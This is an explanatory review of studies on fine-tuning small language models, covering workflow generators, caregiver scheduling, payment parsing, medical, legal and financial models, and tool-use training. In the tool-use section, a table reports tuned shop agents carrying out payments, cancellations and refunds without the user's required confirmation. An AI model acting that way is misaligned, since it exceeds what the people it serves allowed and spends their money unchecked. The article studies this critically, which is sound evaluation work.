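similarity = actions the two programs share in the same order ÷ actions in the longer program

Suppose the correct program sets a timer, gets the forecast and sends an email. A program that does the first two but posts a chat message instead of sending the email scores 2/3, or 0.67. The table gives the results from a test deployment.

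| | GPT-4 with retrieval | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the correct program | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unreadable programs | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Median time to generate a program | 13.0 s | 1.3 s |
| Time within which 90% of programs were ready | 22.5 s | 2.35 s |

The new model was ten times as fast as the old one but made about as many errors. Retrieval remained useful. A version of Mistral trained without retrieved examples produced unreadable programs for 3.9% of requests, compared with 1.4–1.9% for versions trained with three or five examples per request.

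The similarity score ignores the details of each action, so a program that emails the forecast for the wrong city can still score 1. GPT-4 wrote most of the test requests, which were probably tidier than what real users type. The team ran a customer trial before the general release but published no figures from it.

The remaining errors included invented operations, service combinations absent from the training data, and programs too long for the model. Nair and colleagues warn that small models like this one can fail silently, so the application has to check their output.

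Fine-tuning also taught the model two organization-specific rules, one of which was to flag harmful requests. After training on 242 harmful requests, it flagged all 982 in a test and did no worse on ordinary requests. The training and test requests came from the same internal collection, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle new kinds of attack.

The second rule was to prefer one customer's own service over its competitors'. Training on 12 examples raised similarity on that customer's requests only from 0.06 to 0.07. With 64 reworded examples and extra context, similarity reached 0.53, and adding a tag that identified the customer raised it to 0.65. But the test had only 12 requests, so a single program could change the score by up to about 0.08.

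### Choosing which caregivers to contact

A home-care agency may need to contact hundreds of caregivers to fill a shift. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) describes an agent that decides separately whether to contact each caregiver, making up to 1,000 decisions per shift. The live system uses GPT-5.4-nano.

Wang first worked out the rules in the prompt, because changing a prompt takes minutes and retraining a model takes much longer. An early version approved only 2 of 49 caregivers because it treated mild preferences as vetoes. Changing one line raised the number approved to 40. Once the behaviour was stable, Wang fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 11,621 decisions recorded from the live system and tested them on 880 others.

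| | GPT-5.4-nano | Untuned 8B | Tuned 4B | Tuned 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No usable tool call | 0% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Agreement with recorded decisions | 72.7% | 77.4% of usable replies | 86.3% | 91.3% |
| Accuracy according to a human scheduler | 86.6% | 70.5% | 79.7% | 88.8% |
| Median time | 7.1 s | 14.9 s | 2.6 s | 2.9 s |

Fine-tuning eliminated the 8B model's malformed output. The 4B model, trained on the same decisions, still gave no usable tool call in 12% of cases, which ruled it out. An application could detect malformed calls and send them to a larger model, but it can't detect a mistaken approval.

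The 72.7% comes from rerunning GPT-5.4-nano on 150 of its recorded prompts. The tuned model may be more consistent than the model it learned from, as Wang suggests, but 72.7% probably understates GPT-5.4-nano's consistency. If GPT-5.4-nano gave its usual answer 84% of the time and otherwise deviated at random, two runs would agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). A student that always gave the usual answer would then match the recorded decisions 84% of the time, not 91%. Sampling error could explain part of this gap, and the repeat runs may also have used different settings from the original ones.

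The human check is more informative. A professional scheduler judged 192 cases without knowing which model had made each decision. These included all 77 cases where the tuned 8B model disagreed with the recorded decision, and the scheduler agreed with the tuned model in 48 of them. Wang's error rates, weighted to represent the full test set, imply roughly these numbers.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions | GPT-5.4-nano | Tuned 8B |
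|---|---|---|
| Suitable caregivers rejected | 63 | 15 |
| Unsuitable caregivers approved | 71 | 97 |
| Total | 134 | 112 |

The tuned model makes fewer errors overall than GPT-5.4-nano but approves more unsuitable caregivers. If a wrong approval is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the agency would be better off with GPT-5.4-nano. This problem did not appear in the comparison with recorded decisions, where the two models wrongly approved caregivers at about the same rate.

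The test also left out 724 recorded decisions whose prompts were too long for the way Wang ran the small models, and these may well be harder decisions. All the results come from replaying old cases, and the tuned model was not yet handling live requests. Its estimated cost is $0.19–0.38 per 1,000 decisions, compared with $1.90–7.70 for GPT-5.4-nano, but this assumes the agency keeps its hardware running at full capacity.

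### Card payments and relations between names

Card payments leave short, messy text records. A model reading "SQ* WAL-MART #1234" should extract the payment company (Square) and the merchant (Wal-Mart, store 1234). Mastercard uses a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to fill in up to ten such fields.

*How Small Can You Go?* (Huang, Drietomský and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a fine-tuned production model on 1,213 records. The model's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed values, was 96.95%, compared with 75.8% for the best untuned model tested. The fine-tuned model got every field right in 92.4% of records, compared with 47.3% for the best untuned model, but 92 records still had at least one error.

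Some of the untuned models' failures were formatting errors. With one prompt, untuned Llama copied the input into an extra eleventh field in 69% of records.

*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) compares models on relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence with two marked names and chooses the relation between them, such as employer or birthplace. The comparison used nine public datasets, not a deployed system. On the seven general datasets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged an F1 of 0.66 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69, while a fine-tuned Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters reached 0.83. The fine-tuned model scored 0.65 on the hardest dataset.

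RoBERTa, an older type of model that only assigns labels, also beat both commercial models after fine-tuning, so the advantage seems to come from training on labelled examples, regardless of the type of model.

### Why these jobs suit fine-tuning

These tasks allow few kinds of output, such as a yes or no, ten fixed fields or a relation from a list. The inputs are fairly stable, often because the same software assembles every prompt. Experts or software can check the answers, and daily operations or existing datasets supply thousands of examples. Workflow generation is the most open-ended of them because a program can combine thousands of services, and fine-tuning hardly reduced errors there compared with GPT-4.

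The airline's message sorting fits this description well, but replying to a bereaved passenger fits it badly, because many replies could be good and the right one may depend on a rule that changed last week.

Fine-tuning may reduce errors even when the tasks vary, as long as the set of commands stays the same. *String* (2026) describes an operating system for AI agents and reports on four open models fine-tuned on records of tasks that agents had completed in it. On 20 new tasks, some in applications absent from the training data, the models generated between half and four-fifths fewer tokens because they explored less and retried fewer malformed commands. But one of the four was no more likely to complete a task than before.

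The wording and layout of the prompt also need to be the same in production as in training. Christou and Tsoumakas trained some models with two worked examples in every prompt. Those with fewer than a billion parameters averaged 0.78 when the test prompts also had two examples, but only 0.37 when they had none. Shortening the prompt to save money could therefore undo much of the benefit of fine-tuning.

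### A score of 90.6% with no failures caught

In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing*, Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to check transcripts from PayPal's automated debt-collection agent. They used 219 labelled transcripts for training and tuning, and 53 others for testing. One of the model's 18 output fields indicates whether the call's outcome was recorded correctly.

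| | Outcome correct | Outcome wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model output "Pass" | 48 | 5 |
| Model output "Fail" | 0 | 0 |

The model was right in 48 of 53 cases, an accuracy of 90.6%, but it missed all five failures, which are what a compliance team wants such a system to find. A program that always printed "Pass" would have had the same accuracy. Reporting the share of failures caught, which was 0%, would have made the problem obvious.

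Manoharan and colleagues report this flaw and attribute it to the training set, in which about two thirds of outcomes were correct. Training on more wrong outcomes would probably help, but the test set would also need more of them. With only five, a model that catches 45% of wrong outcomes still has a 5% chance of missing them all.

The model's 100% score for judging whether the agent had disclosed that it was an AI is not evidence that fine-tuning worked. The paper credits 20 training examples with slightly wrong disclosures, but a separate program searches each transcript for the exact required phrase and overrides the model's answer. Using a simple rule is good engineering here, but it means the field would score 100% whatever the model produced.

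### Weak baselines and copied mistakes

*Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* also concludes that its system can match the accuracy of leading models, but it compares them only on cost, speed and format. The other studies measure a baseline's accuracy, but the baseline is often weak. One baseline, GPT-4, dates from 2023, and Huang and colleagues compared their tuned models only with untuned models of at most 8 billion parameters. A current leading model with a carefully written prompt and a few dozen examples might do much better than either baseline.

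Christou and Tsoumakas did use recent commercial models, but gave them no worked examples and left them at their default effort settings. Scoring required the exact label, and on the literary datasets 13% of GPT-5.4's replies weren't on the list of allowed labels. A strict output format might have recovered some of the points lost this way. However, the small models' advantage doesn't depend on worked examples, since a tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama averaged 0.82 without any.

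The source of the labels also matters. On a fiction dataset labelled by GPT-4o, the best tuned model scored 0.75 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. On biographical text labelled by humans, the scores were 0.92 and 0.83. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels can learn to reproduce its labelling patterns, including its mistakes, while GPT-5.4 loses points whenever its labels differ from GPT-4o's. The fiction dataset also has far more labels to choose from, so part of the larger gap may reflect a real difference in performance.

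Choosing a model by its test score can inflate results further. Huang and colleagues saved up to 12 versions of each experimental model during training and reported the one that did best on the test set. A company can't choose a version by how well it will do on future payments. This problem doesn't affect the production model's 96.95%.

### What happens after launch?

*Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest live test, a blind comparison among 29,000 Google developers. A version of Gemini trained on Google's internal code and documents needed 23% fewer iterations per turn than the ordinary version, and the survival rate of its code was about 17% higher.

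This is good evidence that training on a company's own data can help people at work. But Google used about a trillion tokens covering many kinds of engineering work, so we can infer little from it about training on a few thousand examples of one task. Kini and colleagues also did not directly compare the training with retrieval.

Even moving a model to a different serving system can change its results. Huang and colleagues put 14 of their small models on a commercial serving platform and repeated the test. Twelve stayed within about a point of their earlier scores, but the two based on a model called Aya lost 2.7 and 5.1 points, for unknown reasons.

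Inputs can change after launch, for example when a strike prompts new kinds of question. Developers can respond by retraining the model on recent messages, but the logs also contain the model's mistakes and inputs that make no sense.

Atreja, White and colleagues (2026), in *Pioneer Agent*, simulated retraining on production logs with a Qwen model that solves maths problems. They created three batches of artificial user logs, each with a larger share of harmful examples, such as questions with false premises, than the last. One method retrained the model on everything, including some of its own uncorrected errors. Their own system filtered out harmful examples and discarded any retrained model that did worse than the previous one.

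| Model accuracy | Unfiltered retraining | Filtered retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Before the noisy logs | 71.6% | 75.9% |
| After the first batch (15% harmful) | 62.6% | 77.6% |
| After the second batch (25% harmful) | 63.3% | 79.1% |
| After the third batch (40% harmful) | 64.7% | 81.2% |

Almost all the damage came from the first batch. Unfiltered retraining lowered the score on a trivia test by only about one point, from 34.0% to 33.1%. The drop of up to 43 points that the abstract attributes to unfiltered retraining is actually the final gap between the two methods on that test.

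A company may get most of the benefit without an elaborate system. In a separate test with correct answers for every training example, unfiltered retraining scored about 64%, training on clean examples alone 71.2%, and the filtering system 72.2%. The last two differ by about six of 572 questions, which could easily be chance. Atreja and colleagues work for Fastino Labs, which built the system. Real logs may also be messier or cleaner than the artificial ones they used.

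The airline could keep a fixed set of old messages, including rare and expensive ones, and test every retrained model on it before release. It should also keep the previous model so it can switch back if complaints rise.

### What fine-tuning repairs

*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (Cersosimo, 2026) reports that fine-tuning helps most when a model already follows the required format but still gets answers wrong. Cersosimo fine-tuned five small models on multiple-choice tasks such as counting and classification, then tested them on 108 held-out questions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model already replied with a single letter every time, and its accuracy rose from 65.7% to 92.6%. The smallest model followed the format 92% of the time, and its accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 31.5%.

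Following the format reliably isn't enough. A model with 360 million parameters followed it 99.9% of the time but gained only 10 points, probably because it was too small to learn the tasks well. All the questions come from 158 templates, so many test questions probably resembled training questions. Scores on some topics also fell.

Atreja and colleagues found the largest gains where models had not learned the required answer format. An untuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 5.3% on multiple-choice science questions because it gave rambling answers instead of choosing an option. Learning the format raised its score to 61.3%, and later changes, including training on worked reasoning, raised it to 72.6%.

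The two findings are compatible. If a model can do a task but formats its answers badly, fixing the format brings a large gain for fairly little effort. Once the format is right, further gains depend on whether the model can learn the boundaries between labels. Both the merchant fields and the rule about a customer's own service required the model to learn such boundaries.

Fine-tuning is much less effective against errors caused by missing knowledge. The same Llama model's score on trivia questions rose from about 0% to 48.6%, and Atreja and colleagues' system attributed the remaining errors to facts that a model of this size lacks. Training the model on those facts can damage its existing knowledge, so retrieval is usually safer.

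Unfamiliar inputs also remain a problem, as they did for the workflow generator when it met new combinations of services. Training a model to act can even make it worse at recognising when it shouldn't. If the airline's sorter has only twelve labels, it will give a message about a lost passport one of them, even if none of them fits. The airline could add a thirteenth label for messages that a person should read, but the model might never use it without plenty of examples of such messages in its training.

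## Does specialising a model in medicine, law or finance make it more accurate?

Some developers train a model on a whole field, such as medicine, so that it can answer a wide range of questions rather than choose from a fixed set of labels. They typically continue its pretraining on journals, court rulings or company reports, then fine-tune it on questions and answers from the field. In medicine, this has usually made models only slightly more accurate, if at all, and the best general models remain well ahead on most questions. A large project in Chinese law improved accuracy much more, but a small one in finance made its model much less accurate.

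### General models against medical ones

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of responses without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The published test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, and over 97% when prompted to reason step by step. Google's medical model, MedGemma, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

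A hospital choosing between these models has good reason to prefer the general ones, but the comparison can't show whether medical training helps, because the general models were almost certainly larger and many were newer. An earlier version of the study compared models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 with three medical models, all derived from Meta's early Llama models. Four of its seven tasks involved matching medical articles to their titles, links or catalogue numbers, which a doctor would look up.

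An old base model can also limit how much text a medical model can process. In *Med-HEAL* (2026), BioMistral-7B scored 48.1% on questions about patients' discharge notes, the lowest of five open models. Its context window holds only about 4,000 tokens, which a long discharge note can nearly fill, and more medical training would not remove that limit.

### The same model before and after medical training

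Comparing a medical model with its own base removes most of these differences. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) did this for seven medical language models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They optimised the prompt separately for each model, because a prompt that suits the medical version can make its base look worse than it is. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was better in 12.1% of comparisons and worse in 38.2%, with no clear difference in the rest.

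*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to ten models. On questions about clinical notes, the medical versions did better in 26.7% of cases and worse in 56.7%. *OpenMedLM* reports that careful prompting can beat fine-tuning on medical questions.

MedGemma is stronger evidence for specialisation. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Gemma 3, the general model it was built from. The table gives scores out of 100.

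| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 52.4 | 64.1 | 74.9 | 86.2 | 93.9 |
| Harder questions from a source not used in training | 11.6 | 14.2 | 15.7 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Retina photographs | 14.4 | 64.9 | 20.3 | 75.3 | 27.7 |
| Chest X-rays from a source not used in training | 32.6 | 48.1 | 26.2 | 49.9 | 37.0 |

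The gains on images are large, and on retinas and chest X-rays even the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma beat a much larger general model. General models have probably seen few labelled retina photographs, whereas medical textbooks and articles are common in ordinary pretraining data. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did better on photographs of skin conditions, scoring 81.0 to the smaller MedGemma's 71.8.

The text results are less impressive. The small model gained 11.7 points on exam questions from a source it had trained on, but only 2.6 on the harder questions. The larger model gained 10 points on the harder questions, but it used extra computation for each text answer, which may account for some of the difference.

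Most of these tests have fixed answers, but Sellergren and colleagues also had three physicians rate each answer to 130 open-ended questions. The physicians judged 15.4% of MedGemma 4B's answers inaccurate, compared with 18.5% for its base model. The difference is about four answers in 130, so it could easily be chance.

An independent test found a similarly small benefit. Yang, Xuan and colleagues turned 1,089 published case reports into conversations that reveal symptoms, scans and laboratory results step by step (*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, 2026). Two language models graded each diagnosis from 0 (wrong) to 2 (fully correct). The rate of unsupported claims is the share of statements in a model's reasoning that the reference reasoning didn't support.

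| | Average grade | Fully correct diagnoses | Change in unsupported claims after medical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.435 | 2.5% | – |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.485 | 2.5% | −6.4 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.591 | 5.8% | – |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.606 | 6.6% | −2.0 points |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 1.140 | 33.9% | – |

Medical training reduced unsupported claims more clearly than it improved diagnoses. The larger Gemma did better than the smaller MedGemma, so increasing the model's size helped more than specialising it. The cases are deliberately difficult, so the scores are weak evidence of how the models would handle an ordinary chest infection.

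*MedVH* found that other image-reading models, fine-tuned on small medical datasets, hallucinated more than general ones, even though they performed better on standard medical tasks. MedGemma may have done better partly because its image component was trained on millions of medical images with text.

In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026), the medical model Meditron 3 8B tied with the general Llama 3.1 8B at 80% on diagnosis questions, while another medical model, MediChat-LLaMA 3, scored 59%. The paper suggests that fine-tuning made MediChat lose some of its general abilities. But MediChat appears from its name to be based on the earlier Llama 3, which may explain part of the gap.

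*Do Clinical Question Answering Systems Really Need Specialised Medical Fine Tuning?* (2026) uses the term "specialisation fallacy" for the belief that medical models are inherently better. Its proposed method, which adjusts a model's internal activity while the model answers, improved accuracy by up to 6% without retraining. The method helped both general and medical models, so the result shows that medical training isn't the only option, but not that it is useless.

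### A legal model that beat larger general ones

The best text-based result for specialisation comes from Chinese law. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to produce legal reasoning followed by a decision. They took 2.73 million questions and answers from judicial documents, used DeepSeek-R1, a larger general model, to generate the reasoning connecting each question to its answer, and then filtered out poor examples.

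Legal reasoning is often several times longer than the decision it supports. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so with 900 tokens of reasoning and 100 of decision, the decision gets only 10% of the weight. Hu and colleagues averaged the two parts separately:

loss = λ × average loss per reasoning token + (1 − λ) × average loss per decision token

With λ at 0.5, the decision would get half the weight however long the reasoning is. Reinforcement learning followed, mainly rewarding correct final answers. It also used six other rewards, one at a time, such as a check that the cited statutes exist. When a reward stopped improving results on a separate set of questions, the system dropped it and went back to the best earlier version of the model.

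The first two columns below come from a test of 3,462 real Chinese cases. The third comes from a separate test on rules for judges in New York. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Chinese cases, average | Choosing the right statutes | New York judicial ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| WisdomInterrogatory (older legal model) | 37.3 | 15.8 | 38.7 |
| DISC-LawLLM-7B (older legal model) | 44.8 | 18.1 | 63.0 |
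| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 9.9 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after legal training | 64.5 | 43.7 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.1 | 31.5 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B after legal training | 77.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.0 | 42.2 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.7 | 64.4 | 76.4 |

Both models scored much higher than their own base models, so this result doesn't depend on comparing old models with new ones. Most of Qwen's gain came from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised its average from 64.1 to 74.0. Weighting the decision more heavily raised it to 76.7, and reinforcement learning added about another point.

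The choice of base model matters as much as the legal training. After training on millions of legal examples, Llama 3.1 8B only just matched Qwen3-8B, which had not been given the same training. The choice of base model also helps explain the poor scores of the older legal models. For example, WisdomInterrogatory was built on Baichuan1-7B, a Chinese model from 2023, according to *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026).

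The test favours the trained models in some ways. The answers are details found in judgments, such as charges, fines and sentence lengths, and the training examples came from similar documents. Hu and colleagues also didn't test a general model that could search the statutes. With search, Gemini 3 Pro might have chosen statutes as well as the trained models did. In New York judicial ethics, where the team had far less training data, the tuned Qwen did much worse than GPT-5.1.

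Broad legal training may also matter less than training on the exact task. In *LAMUS* (2026), general-purpose models beat legal ones at labelling the parts of arguments in US court decisions, while fine-tuning for that task improved performance by 9.27%.

### Financial summaries with invented revenue

Fine-tuning can also make a model sound more professional while making it less accurate. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) used LoRA to train two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained the first on about 1,000 examples of financial language, and for the second they added about 500 questions on financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises.

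All three models then summarised 240 short financial texts, 80 of them from real company filings. Half the texts contained no absolute amounts, though some had percentages. Li and Liu sorted unsupported statements into three levels by how hard they are to detect. First-level errors are amounts with a currency, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a simple search for currency symbols and numbers can find. Second-level errors are amounts without a currency, such as "3.3 billion", which a checker has to compare with the source. Third-level errors are unsupported percentages and claims that only imply a quantity, such as "maintained stable debt levels".

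| Share of summaries flagged | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.4% | 3.3% | 17.9% |
| Trained on financial language | 82.5% | 34.6% | 3.8% |
| Also trained on concepts and calculations | 90.8% | 45.8% | 13.3% |

The abstract gives 98% for the last model at level 1, but the detailed results support 90.8%. The original model's figures include false alarms. The detector flagged some amounts that the model had copied correctly from real filings, and at level 3 it flagged accurate paraphrases, for example when both source and summary described something as stable. The level 3 results therefore can't show whether training increased implied claims.

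The clearest evidence comes from the 120 texts without amounts, because any amount in their summaries must be invented. The original model invented an amount in 0.8% of its summaries of these texts, compared with 96.7% after training on financial language and 90.0% with the additional material.

In one source text, a company's data-centre revenue had grown by 142%. The original model repeated this correctly. The model trained on financial language reported revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of that model's summaries, regardless of the source. The model had apparently learned that financial summaries contain certain figures, and supplied them when the source didn't.

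Poor arithmetic doesn't explain these errors. In a separate test, training on calculations alone raised the share of answers within 1% of the right value from 0% to 32%. Li and Liu argue that calculation exercises make invented figures more common. As a check, they trained another model on 3,500 examples of financial language only. Its level 1 rate was 64.6%, so a larger training set doesn't explain the 90.8%. But this model often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left less room for inventions. The extra material also included the questions on concepts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of calculation exercises.

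The original model dates from 2023, and the training examples were synthetic and apparently repetitive. A larger set that included many summaries without amounts might have avoided the problem. The result shows how badly a small fine-tuning project can go wrong, but it isn't an estimate for financial models in general. A company should also test more than the skill it wanted to improve, because the same training raised an automatic quality score for extracting key points from 3.8 to 4.9 out of 5 but lowered the score for summaries from 4.7 to 1.6.

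### Should facts come from training or from documents?

A model for professional use has to get particular facts right, such as a drug's maximum dose or the current wording of a statute. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) tested how well fine-tuning teaches such facts in another technical field, software documentation. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,260 questions and answers about a programming library called Lamini.

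The model got about 82% of the test questions right, but those questions closely resembled the ones it was trained on. A harder test used 39 function and parameter names that were probably new to the model. The purpose is easy to guess from some names, such as "add_data", but not from others, such as "test_cache". The test had stages, and each name had to pass one to reach the next.

| Stage | Revealing names passed (of 23) | Other names passed (of 16) |
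|---|---|---|
| Describe what it does | 20 | 3 |
| Name it when given a task | 9 | 0 |
| Choose it from a list of similar names | 1 | 0 |
| Recognise its equivalent in other software | 0 | 0 |

The model's descriptions seem to be mostly guesses based on the names. Porwal and colleagues didn't test the model before fine-tuning, so they can't show that training made hallucination worse. The training set was also small, and newer models may learn more from it. But they used retrieval to produce the reference descriptions, giving the untuned model the relevant documentation. They evidently considered its summaries more reliable than the tuned model's recall.

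Retrieval clearly improved answers on HalluHard and, when the system chose the right version of each statute, in the German law tests. Training a model on a new law can weaken its knowledge of similar facts, but retrieval avoids this because it leaves the weights unchanged.

Fine-tuning and retrieval can work together. Hassan (2025), in *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems*, fine-tuned Llama 2 for a system that retrieves medical literature. The tuned model scored 71.8% on PubMedQA, a set of research questions, compared with 55.4% for the untuned baseline. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from learning about medicine and how much from learning about the test. PubMedQA accepts only yes, no or maybe, and always answering yes would also score about 55%.

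### Errors with the right document present

A model can hallucinate even when retrieval finds the right document. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Language Language Models on Medical Textbooks* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model hallucinated in 19.7% of its answers, although it received the textbook passage it needed for each question. Since 98.8% of its responses got the top rating for plausibility, at least 18.5% must have been both hallucinated and fully plausible, and a doctor would have had to read the passage to notice the errors.

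*Med-HEAL* describes one such error by BioMistral. The model correctly reported that a patient's haemoglobin had risen from 9.0 to 11.6, then concluded that it had not improved. A better search system couldn't have prevented this, because the model had already found the right numbers.

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at using the text it is given. Even when Li and Liu's texts contained amounts, the detector flagged an unsupported amount in 69% of summaries by the model trained on financial language, and in 92% by the version with additional training. Some of these flags may be false alarms, but the invented cash flow figures are real errors. A bank that uses retrieval to give such a model the right report could still get last year's standard phrases with made-up numbers.

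### Which remedy suits which error?

In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, physicians attributed 64–72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge. Yang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model recognised the fever, abnormal brain scan and positive antibody test of a patient with tick-borne encephalitis but diagnosed a different inflammatory disease. More medical facts might not have helped, since the model already had the important ones.

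A stronger general model is the better remedy for errors like these. More reasoning can also help, though the evidence is mixed. Step-by-step prompts significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons in the 2025 study. In Yang and colleagues' test, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to medium improved its average grade from 1.031 to 1.140. However, the reasoning versions of three smaller Qwen models did worse than the ordinary versions.

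For facts that change or that a user needs to verify, retrieval is the safer choice, provided someone tests how well the model uses the documents. A law firm could test this by giving the model a hundred past questions, each with the right statute, and counting the answers that contradict the statute or add something that isn't in it.

Specialised training makes most sense where general models were trained on few relevant examples, as with retina photographs, or where a small model must be used. For example, privacy rules may stop a hospital from sending patient records to an outside company, but the hospital can run an open model on its own computers. A model the size of MedGemma may then be the best available choice, even though GPT-5 gives more accurate diagnoses.

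The hospital would still have to compare the specialised model with new general models of the same size. The untuned Qwen3-8B beat both older legal models by about 20 points or more, so their specialist training no longer gave them an advantage. Hu and colleagues used the same method on two different base models, which suggests that a good set of training examples can remain useful after the model it was made for is replaced.

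## Does training a model to use tools teach it when not to use them?

Fine-tuning on examples of tool use helps small models produce valid calls and invent fewer tools. But it often also makes them call a tool when no available tool fits the request. An airline's assistant with this problem might respond to a question about lost luggage by opening a refund claim, because the refund tool is the closest one it has.

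### Training on calls that worked

Developers often build tool-use training data by writing a request and then working out which calls would answer it, but some of those calls may fail. Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, instead put together sequences of tool calls first, ran them, discarded the ones that failed, and then had a language model write requests to match the rest.

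They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on 1,000 of these examples and tested them on 200 others. With thinking on, fine-tuning reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's calls to invented tools from 3.19% to 0.23% of all calls, and its malformed calls from 2.58% to zero. The 9-billion-parameter model already made almost no errors of either kind, but fine-tuning raised the share of tasks on which it reached a final answer from 53.5% to 86%. Many of those answers were probably wrong, since the tuned models matched less than 10% of the numbers in the reference answers.

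Every request came from calls that had worked, so a suitable tool always existed. The test therefore can't show what the models would do without one.

### More calls, fewer refusals

Saidzoda, Maxudov and colleagues (2026), in *Saidzoda-Tajik-LFM-2.6B*, adapted a small open model to turn Tajik requests into tool calls, for uses such as call centres. They continued its pretraining on Tajik web pages, then fine-tuned it on tool calls in Tajik and English and on general Tajik instructions. The share of Tajik requests it handled exactly right rose from 20.7% to 64.1%, while its English score stayed at about 77%.

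The test also had 29 requests for which the available tool was unsuitable. In English, the original model correctly made no call on 18 of them (62.1%) and the adapted model on 9 (31.0%). In Tajik, the number of correct responses fell from 9 to 2. With so few requests, the size of the drop is uncertain, though the English result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The original model's Tajik score was at first 89.7%, which would have made the drop look far worse. The scoring program recognised calls only in the model's official format, so when the model used another format, as it often did, the program counted the call as an abstention. A model that can't produce a readable call can therefore look very cautious.

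Saidzoda and colleagues suspect that a filter in their data preparation caused the drop. It kept only conversations with at least one tool call, which removed 15,144 of the 78,362 conversations with tools in their largest source. The training set also contained 44,141 general instructions, but none came with tools. The model therefore never saw an example where it had tools but was right not to use them. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't tested it by retraining the model with the missing conversations. The extra pretraining may also have contributed, since it damaged the model's tool calling before fine-tuning restored it.

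### Which examples teach a model to decline?

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, compared several training sets on one model, Qwen3 4B. Their own examples came from a simulated office, where an assistant uses 18 tools to manage contacts, a calendar, email and tasks. They mixed these with about 15,000 public examples of tool use.

The table shows how each version did on requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark, and on 547 tasks in a simulated online shop. None of the shop's tools appeared in training, and the assistant had to get the user's confirmation before any payment, cancellation or refund.

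| Training set | Declined when no function fitted (of 240) | Called a function when one fitted (of 400) | Shop tasks completed | Payments, cancellations and refunds without confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 213 | 400 | 74% | 7 |
| Office and public examples | 230 | 26 | 79% | 37 |
| The same, with stock refusals filtered out | 180 | 400 | 83% | 24 |
| Filtered, with some tools missing | 180 | 400 | 78% | 42 |
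| Filtered, with near misses | 215 | 400 | 74% | 64 |

After filtering, every public example contained a call. The tuned model then tended to call whichever function was closest in topic to the request. When asked for compound interest, for example, it called a mortgage calculator.

Kovalenko and Redchych first tried to fix this by removing the necessary tool from 299 of the 2,987 office tasks and making a short refusal the right answer. After this training, the model declined exactly as often on the benchmark as before. The examples could teach it to decline when no tool on the list looked useful, but that lesson didn't apply to the benchmark, where one of the functions always looks plausible. The training did help when a user asked for a reply to someone who had never written, raising the model's success rate on those tasks from 19% to 58%.

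Their next training set used near misses, which are requests paired with a tool on the same subject that can't do what the user wants. For example, an airline customer might ask for a seat fee refund when the tool can refund only whole tickets. They made these by taking public requests and replacing the original tools with one to three others on a similar topic. The original model declined 3,831 of 6,000 such requests, and they used 1,500 of its refusals as training examples. The tuned model then declined 215 of the 240 benchmark requests, about as many as the original.

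This method probably preserves an existing skill more than it teaches a new one, because the examples include only cases where the original model already declined to use a tool. It may not help with near misses that the original model would have got wrong.

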